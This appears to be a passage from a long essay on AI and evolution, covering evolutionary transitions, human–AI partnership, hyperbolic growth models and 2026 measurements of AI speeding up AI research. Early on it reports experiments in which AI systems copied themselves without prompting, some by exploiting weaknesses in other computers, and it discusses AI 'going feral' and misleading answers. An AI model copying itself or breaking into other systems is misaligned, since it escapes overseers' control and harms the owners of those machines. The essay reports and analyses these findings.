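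Boudry also thinks that people misread AI behaviour when they call it deception. A moth's false eyespots help its genes to spread, but a deployed language model gains no copies by misleading someone. He thinks it is imitating the deceptive people in its training data. *Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave like an organism, because their histories are so different. These arguments are a good reason not to infer a drive to survive from a misleading answer. They are less reassuring about the ecosystem scenario, where any behaviour that helped a system to spread would become more common, whatever its origin.

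The evidence has also changed since the original paper. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry described the agents known to them as incapable of full self-replication. In their reply, published in July 2026, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. But to go feral, a domesticated system would need the ability to copy itself more than any other ability.

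Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell how far a system has gone in this direction. They would check whether it can copy itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or weights persist, how it produces variants, what selects among them, and whether it has access to resources such as cloud computers. They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records. Researchers could use these records to see which variants spread and whether people had chosen them for the traits that helped them spread, which would make much of the dispute with Boudry an empirical question.

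### Ordinary evolution or a major transition?

AI could evolve without being a major transition. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of one, though, in the growing complexity of AI systems, the new forms of heredity that adapters and merges provide, and the teams of agents that are starting to work as larger units. According to The Brighter Side of News, they also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the systems and deployment rules prevent open-ended evolution.

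In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes that AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution, because people can copy models, the models vary, and some variants are more likely to be reused. But he points out that growing complexity and new ways of organising information also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so he does not think they show that AI belongs on the list of transitions yet. He would count AI as a transition if it led to a new realm of intelligent life, or to a partnership between humans and machines that produced a new kind of individual.

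Brooks's caution is consistent with Szathmáry's view in 2015 that nobody can predict whether a transition will be major or limited. The evidence from teams of agents is particularly thin. West and colleagues require that the members of a new individual be unable to replicate outside it, but people can copy any model in a team and use it elsewhere. A company can also save a team's whole configuration and start it again, which is closer to reproduction, but the company still does the reproducing.

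### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination, which is the kind of partnership Brooks has in mind. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide. One day humans might supply the energy and reproduction while AI handles the information.

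Mutual dependence alone would not create a new individual. People and wheat depend on each other, but a farmer's children do not inherit the farmer's wheat as part of their own development. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey focused on transitions that create a new unit of selection. In his 2026 paper, he asks how something a lineage makes for itself could become part of such a unit, and calls this an autogenic transition.

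The best biological evidence that a lineage can produce a separate evolving population from within comes from contagious cancers. Tumour cells that arose in the bodies of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish now pass from animal to animal and evolve on their own. These cancers remain harmful to their hosts, so they show how a new lineage can begin but not how it becomes part of a larger individual. For that, the human–AI combination would itself have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Rainey considers three routes:

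| Route | How it would work | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| AI that persists without reproducing | AI systems change which people and groups succeed | Combinations of humans and AI do not reproduce as units |
| AI with lineages of its own | AI systems reproduce, evolve and form lasting partnerships with people | Independent AI lineages whose success is tied to that of their human partners |
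| AI that children inherit | Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used | A stable rule that makes this happen in every generation |

AI that persists without reproducing may already be able to evolve in a looser sense. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce, because some last longer than others. But that would not make humans and AI one individual in Rainey's sense, which requires offspring.

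Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. Parents already pass on devices, accounts and settings, and an institution could require them to do so. But selection would be slow. Suppose families with a certain kind of AI raised 10 per cent more children than others. On the earlier calculation, that kind of AI would need about 70 generations, or 1,400 years, to spread from one family in 1,024 to half the population. Companies would have replaced the technology many times by then. Selection could act on the combination of family and AI only if some trait survived all those replacements, and if families' systems kept differing even though a few companies supplied them.

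Businesses could change much faster. They vary and compete, but they do not usually produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this by storing a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form that someone could copy to a new site, where the copy would recruit new people. Franchise chains already do something similar with manuals, so AI would make an existing kind of copying more accurate. But such a firm would still be a weaker sort of individual than a cell or a body, because its employees can leave and have children whatever happens to the firm.

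Hochberg stresses that past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more stable forms of organisation. Rainey is less reassuring about who would lose autonomy. In the eukaryotic cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondria, which the nucleus controls. He sees no reason why the partner that began the process should end up in control, so humans could end up as the controlled partner, as the mitochondria did. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a combination that evolved as one individual would need further organisation to think as one.

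### Did culture open a channel that AI already has?

The other comparison between AI and earlier transitions concerns the pace of change. Some researchers expect AI to make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did compared with other apes. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that the human leap gives no reason to expect this. His argument has four steps:

- Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, because only genes pass to the next generation.
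- Humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on what they had learned.
- AI training already carries what it has learned from one stage to the next.
- AI therefore has no comparable store of lost learning to recover, and the human case does not suggest that a leap is due.

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, disputes the claim that only genes pass to the next generation. Young animals imitate their parents, inherit microbes and chemical signals from them, and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations altered, such as a beaver's pond. He also mentions that about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain are mirror neurons, which respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. He argues that if passing on what one has learned is so useful, it would be surprising for evolution not to have used it before humans appeared.

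Kulveit is right that such channels exist, but most of them carry very little general knowledge. A beaver can inherit a dam without learning how to build a better one. Monkeys also imitate rather little, so their mirror neurons are poor evidence that they pass on much of what they learn. Pope's claim is too strong for animals in general, but a weaker version holds: before humans, learning that passed between generations seldom built up.

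The claim that culture caused the leap by increasing how much information people could transmit is harder to defend. Kulveit suggests that culture began a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread and competed across many brains. This search could have started abruptly without a large increase in transmission, because a small increase can determine whether a technique dies out or spreads. If each person who knows a technique passes it on to 0.9 others on average, a technique with 1,000 practitioners has about 5 left after 50 rounds, but if the average is 1.1, it has about 117,000.

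He also imagines a world in which reciting one particular string of 128 bits is a magic spell that makes people much more successful. People might be able to pass on 128 bits for a very long time before anyone found the right string among the 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A discovery would then cause the leap without any extra capacity. Nobody has found such a string, but grammar or the control of fire might have had a similar effect.

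The archaeological record does not settle which explanation is right. Miyagawa and colleagues estimate that people were capable of language some 90,000 years before new tools and art multiplied in Europe, so a wider channel for information evidently did not produce all its effects at once. Kulveit adds that thousands of generations of life with culture have since changed human bodies and brains. Children's great capacity to learn from others may therefore be a result of culture rather than its original cause.

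Pope's account of AI is also only partly right. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, and developers can build on those weights. But Kulveit points out that GPT-4, a model from 2023, doesn't carry anything new you explain to it into the next conversation. Systems that save memories have reduced this loss. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent improves its instructions, skills and memory while it works and can also update its model. Still, if millions of copies of a model each work out something useful and nobody collects it, most of that learning disappears when their sessions end, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies.

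A good method of pooling what all those copies learn could therefore open a new channel for AI, which might produce a leap even on Pope's theory. The gain might also be modest, because companies already train new models on some records of how people use the old ones. Pope's argument weakens any forecast that relies on the human example alone. But it does not show that AI progress will be smooth, because AI might leap ahead for reasons that had no counterpart in human evolution.

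### Copying a skill and using a library

Computers could already copy programs exactly, but someone first had to put the knowledge into code. That is hard for many skills, such as straightening wood for an arrow. Neural networks can also learn skills that nobody can fully write down, such as recognising speech, yet anyone with the weights can copy the whole skill. Copying the 200-gigabyte network takes less than three minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A person would need about 5,000 years to take in that many bits at 10 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister found for people. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because the file contains less information than its size allows, but no human teacher can transfer a whole skill at any speed.

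Copying a network's weights is a new way of transmitting learned information, so it arguably meets the broad criterion of the 1995 list, though not the narrower one, which requires a new individual. But weights work only in a network with a matching design. To pass a skill to a network with a different design, developers often have the first network produce many examples and train the second on them. This is closer to teaching than to copying, and the second network may learn the skill imperfectly.

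In Henrich's model, exact copying removes both the average loss of skill and the variation that lets some learners surpass their teacher. A skill then needs no minimum number of learners to survive, so a loss like Tasmania's becomes much less likely, but the skill does not improve either. Improvement has to come from further training or from a search for better variants. If a culture loses nothing and adds a fixed number of techniques each generation, its stock grows without limit but at a steady pace. Growth accelerates only if having more techniques makes new ones easier to find.

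A book or a database used to lead to a discovery only if a person read it. A language model can read what people wrote for each other, so it can directly use the external memory built up over the past 5,000 years. An agent can take an idea from a paper, turn it into a program, test it and store the result where other agents will find it, without a person reading anything in between.

Computers had made discoveries before, but they usually searched a range of possibilities that a programmer had defined. AutoML-Zero, one of the examples that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use, still worked this way. It started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. An agent that can read the literature can also find possibilities there that its programmer did not include.

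How long such a process can run without people depends on how it tests its results. A computer can check in seconds whether a program gives the right output, and it can check a formal proof line by line, so in these cases the process can discard failures and build on successes by itself. But a new drug has to be tested in patients, which may take three years however many candidates AI proposes.

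## Would automating research make growth explode?

If AI agents can make discoveries that improve AI, each discovery may speed up the next. Economists can forecast the effect of this loop with a standard equation for how research effort and existing knowledge produce new ideas. Milestone curves can also run to infinity, but this equation includes the factors that set the pace, which researchers can measure separately.

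### An equation for ideas

Let A be the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people or machines, and let R be research effort. New ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ.

The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add to the rate of discovery. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ determines how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help on balance, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if easy discoveries run out faster than new tools appear.

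Suppose research effort grows by *n* per cent a year and φ is below 1. The growth of A then settles at the rate where extra effort exactly makes up for harder problems:

g = λn / (1 − φ).

The ratio r = λ/(1 − φ) measures returns to research, or how much progress a given increase in research effort yields as the easier discoveries run out. If r is 0.5, effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep A growing by 2 per cent. If effort stops growing, A's growth rate falls towards zero.

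The result is different if ideas bring in more researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ). When λ + φ equals 1, A grows exponentially. When λ + φ is more than 1, or equivalently r is more than 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate then rises as A grows, and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation.

Take λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, and let A start at 1 and grow by 2 per cent a year at first. Then

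dA/dt = 0.02·A^1.5, which gives A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)².

After 50 years A is 4 and grows by 4 per cent a year. After 90 years it is 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year. The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The formula divides by zero at 100 years, or in general after 1/(εg) years, where *g* is the starting growth rate and ε is λ + φ − 1. A cannot become infinite in reality, so at least one assumption must fail before then.

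### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. They used 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

matched them to within about 7 per cent. On this curve the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people. Population becomes infinite late in 2026, and the paper named Friday 13 November as the day. According to Time, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

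Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve in terms of information. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded. But people can cooperate because they can communicate, so a larger population may be better at dealing with nature. The researchers suggested treating humanity as a single player in a game against its surroundings.

The equation fit well at first. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was slightly ahead of the curve. Population then fell far behind. The equation gives 179 billion people for November 2025, but there were about 8.2 billion. The doomsday date passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive.

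The 1960 paper also claimed that its doomsday date did not depend much on when someone made the forecast. It said that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures of their own times. That would be an advantage over milestone curves, whose end dates tend to fall near the list maker's present. But Charlemagne had no figures for world population. Modern scholars estimated them much later, and their method matters for this claim.

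### One hyperbola or several steps?

The economist Michael Kremer supplied the missing theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his simplest model, λ and φ are both 1, and everyone counts as a researcher, since anyone might have a useful idea. Better techniques produce more food, but people have more children until income per person falls back to where it was. Better technology therefore raises population, and a larger population makes technology grow faster, so both grow at a percentage rate proportional to population.

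Kremer also used a test that did not require fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people have more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the prediction, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

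The economist Robin Hanson sees past growth as a series of jumps between steady rates rather than one accelerating curve. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times faster again. If another jump of similar size came, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Growth within each period is exponential, so this model doesn't predict that the economy would become infinite by some date. But the forecast relies on only two past jumps, and the figures don't show what would cause a third or when it would happen.

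In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbola and fitted it to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. He found that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by roughly 46 per cent. The fitted curve gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, but growth has been below the curve for decades. Starting from actual growth of about 3 per cent a year, the rule 1/(εg) with ε = 0.55 gives 61 years, or about 2080. Roodman took his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady recent growth suggests, rather than as a literal forecast of the date.

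Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions the data behind all these curves. Most early population figures are little better than guesses. Published estimates for 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 10 million. Garfinkel argues that the fits depend mostly on the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, and that a few separate changes in the growth rate would explain the record about as well as a smooth hyperbola.

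More recent work on population partly supports him. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko argues that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. If Yakovenko is right, Kremer's loop describes only about three centuries well, rather than the full twelve thousand years, but the early data are too poor to be sure of that either.

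### How the loop broke

World population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent. Women had about five children on average then and have a little over two now. In this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, people chose to have smaller families as they became richer, healthier and better educated. New techniques still raised output, but the extra output no longer led to extra people, so R stopped rising with A.

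Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. Economic growth continued because countries moved a larger share of their people into research and gave them better equipment. But a country can raise that share only until everyone suitable is a researcher. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. A child takes more than twenty years to become a scientist, while a company with a capable model can buy chips and start another copy in minutes.

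Better AI could lead to more AI research in two ways. If it raises income, companies can buy more chips and run more copies, though this depends on factories and power stations. If it finds more efficient software, the same chips can do the work of more researchers. The second route is faster, so much of the argument about an explosion concerns the returns to AI software research.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

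Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected the best-known evidence on returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Keeping up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They found that progress per researcher also fell in farming and medicine, and that across the American economy it halved about every 13 years.

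Research can explode even if ideas get harder to find, as long as r is above 1, though people often cite this paper as proof that it cannot. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, which makes r about 5. If the number of chip designers had doubled every time chip density did, progress would have been explosive, even though each doubling was harder than the last. It was not explosive because the designers were people, whose number did not double with chip density. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of only about a third, so research effort would have to rise with at least the cube of A for growth to sustain itself.

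Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1, the strength at which self-improvement just sustains itself. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI's self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that progress already requires exponentially growing resources and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

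Automation could also bring a sudden jump in research effort, which matters as well as the value of r. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, λ is 0.6, and from now on AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. The table shows what happens if r is slightly above or below 1.

| Returns to research | Research effort starts at today's level | Research effort first jumps tenfold |
|---|---|---|
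| r = 1.2 | Infinite after about 9 years | Infinite after about 2.3 years |
| r = 0.8 | Progress slows from the start | Progress beats the old pace for about 4.5 years, then slows below it |

In the last case, software would improve 10,000-fold in those four and a half years, compared with about 150-fold at the old pace. Growth would not explode in the mathematical sense, but for practical purposes the size of the jump can matter as much as whether the loop sustains itself.

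### Experiments, electricity and factories

A tenfold jump in research effort is hard to achieve, because research depends on other things besides researchers, such as experiments. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the work takes 50.5 per cent of the old time, so research is not quite twice as fast.

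That example assumes that nothing can replace an experiment. If researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking longer about each one, AI helps more. A common assumption is that the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. A hundredfold increase in labour then makes progress ten times faster with the same computers. So the same improvement in AI could speed up research by a factor of two or ten, depending on how easily thought can replace experiments.

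Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI laboratories. Labour replaced compute easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The number of researchers and the amount of compute have mostly grown together, so few cases show what happens when only one of them grows.

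A loop that depends on hardware also faces physical limits. If all the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted in March 2026 were in H100 chips, the chips alone would draw about 14 gigawatts. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, then in six to seven years AI would need as much electricity as the world now generates. Someone has to build the power stations, and a chip factory takes years to construct and equip. AI could eventually speed up this work with better designs and robots, but until it does, the speed at which people can build will limit this part of the loop.

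### The laboratories in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that agents were active for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human in its research organisation. Its successor, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gave a figure of 5.7. Both figures measure how long agents run rather than what they achieve.

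According to the November results summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for four to eight hours. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated during this time, so better choices of task may explain part of the gain. Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

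A survey in the same report gives a rough idea of how much agents help. The median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, agents make labour about 1.7 times as productive. Under the square-root rule for labour and compute, progress would be only about 30 per cent faster. The answers were hypothetical, and people may misjudge what they would lose.

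The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there and estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

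This estimate calls for caution, partly because it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations, that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The tasks also had clear answers, which much research lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns stood in the way of further acceleration, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

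Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate with the same kind of equation. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so if AI doubled overall progress through software alone, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as effective. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining it requires a larger gain in labour's effectiveness, which she estimates at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra's figure is far above the 1.7 that the OpenAI survey suggests. The companies may differ that much, but the gap may also reflect the imprecision of both methods.

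Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that calculations like Cotra's leave out a likely increase in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of this compute, which is separate from what it uses to train its final models. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software improves 2.5 times as fast and compute for experiments is unchanged, labour must be 5.3 times as effective. If that compute has also risen 2.5-fold above its old trend, labour need only be 2.5 times as effective. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument rests partly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and the company's own records would settle how much compute it gave to experiments.

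In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that a month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old rate, as Naam suggests.

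Benchmarks may also exaggerate how close full automation is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80 per cent success. A projection from benchmark scores gave nearly 27 hours for the best models in September. His analysis of the companies' own data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He acknowledges that benchmarks favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check.

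Mathematics is the clearest case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the annual rate of 64 compares with an earlier record of four. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only repeats what people already know. They also show how fast research can go when a proof checker replaces laboratory experiments. But they don't measure r. To complete the feedback loop, the new theorems would have to make AI better at research, and most of them concern problems that AI developers don't need to solve.

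Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that growth is hyperbolic. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for models that reason before they answer. That looks more like one of Hanson's steps than von Foerster's curve, though several other accelerating curves also fitted well. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the growth rate even if compute grew no faster than before, and we will need more than one year of data to see whether that happens.

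### Did evolution have increasing returns?

These estimates of returns all come from human research and its automation, but Phil Goetz's *Information theory and FOOM* (2009) tried to draw a conclusion from the history of life. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of machine intelligence.) Goetz compared how evolution and science turn information into results. By a count he cites, about 64 per cent of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, had evolved before eukaryotes split from prokaryotes some 2 billion years ago. New domains have evolved more slowly since then, yet intelligence has increased faster. Goetz writes that with half the information in human DNA one could build a bacterium at best, and with 95 to 99 per cent of it a chimpanzee, so the last few per cent seem to have had the largest effect.

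Science appears to do the opposite. The number of scientists and papers doubled every 10 to 15 years, while important discoveries doubled only every 50 to 100. At the midpoints of those ranges, effort doubled six times, a 64-fold increase, for each doubling of important discoveries. That makes r about one-sixth, lower than the one-third that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the American economy.

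Goetz concluded that existing knowledge must imply far more than people have worked out from it, and that an AI that drew inferences as productively as evolution could advance enormously without new data. The argument assumes that producing knowledge from data is like producing intelligence from genes, an assumption he identified as its weak point.

The figures for evolution are doubtful even before considering the premise. The chimpanzee example compares a human genome with a complete, working genome that shares most of its sequence. Deleting a random 5 per cent of human DNA would more likely be fatal than produce a chimpanzee. The last changes had large effects because everything before them was in place, which doesn't show that each new bit was worth more. One of the post's readers also objected that much of the information about how to survive lies in when genes are active, which a count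 of protein domains misses.

The premise also fails because a brain learns from its surroundings rather than deducing its knowledge from its genome, so the growth of intelligence doesn't show how much one can infer from a fixed body of data. An AI that had reasoned perfectly about every published paper would still not know the result of an experiment that nobody had done. Mathematics is the exception, because its theorems follow from what mathematicians already accept. The mathematical results of 2026 support Goetz's conclusion that people had left a great deal undiscovered, but not his argument from evolution.

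The forecast of an explosion therefore hardly depends on the history of genes and nervous systems. The condition that r must exceed 1, the end dates and the effect of bottlenecks all follow from the growth equation and data on the past few centuries.

The equation assumes that every researcher can use the whole stock of ideas, which was far from true when knowledge travelled by word of mouth. Language, writing and printing each brought more of the stock within reach, so each should have raised δ, the speed at which a given number of people turn old ideas into new ones. Growth would then have risen in steps as each medium spread, much as in Hanson's account. Economic historians could test this by looking for such a rise in regions that adopted printing at different times, where the records are better than the world population figures for antiquity.
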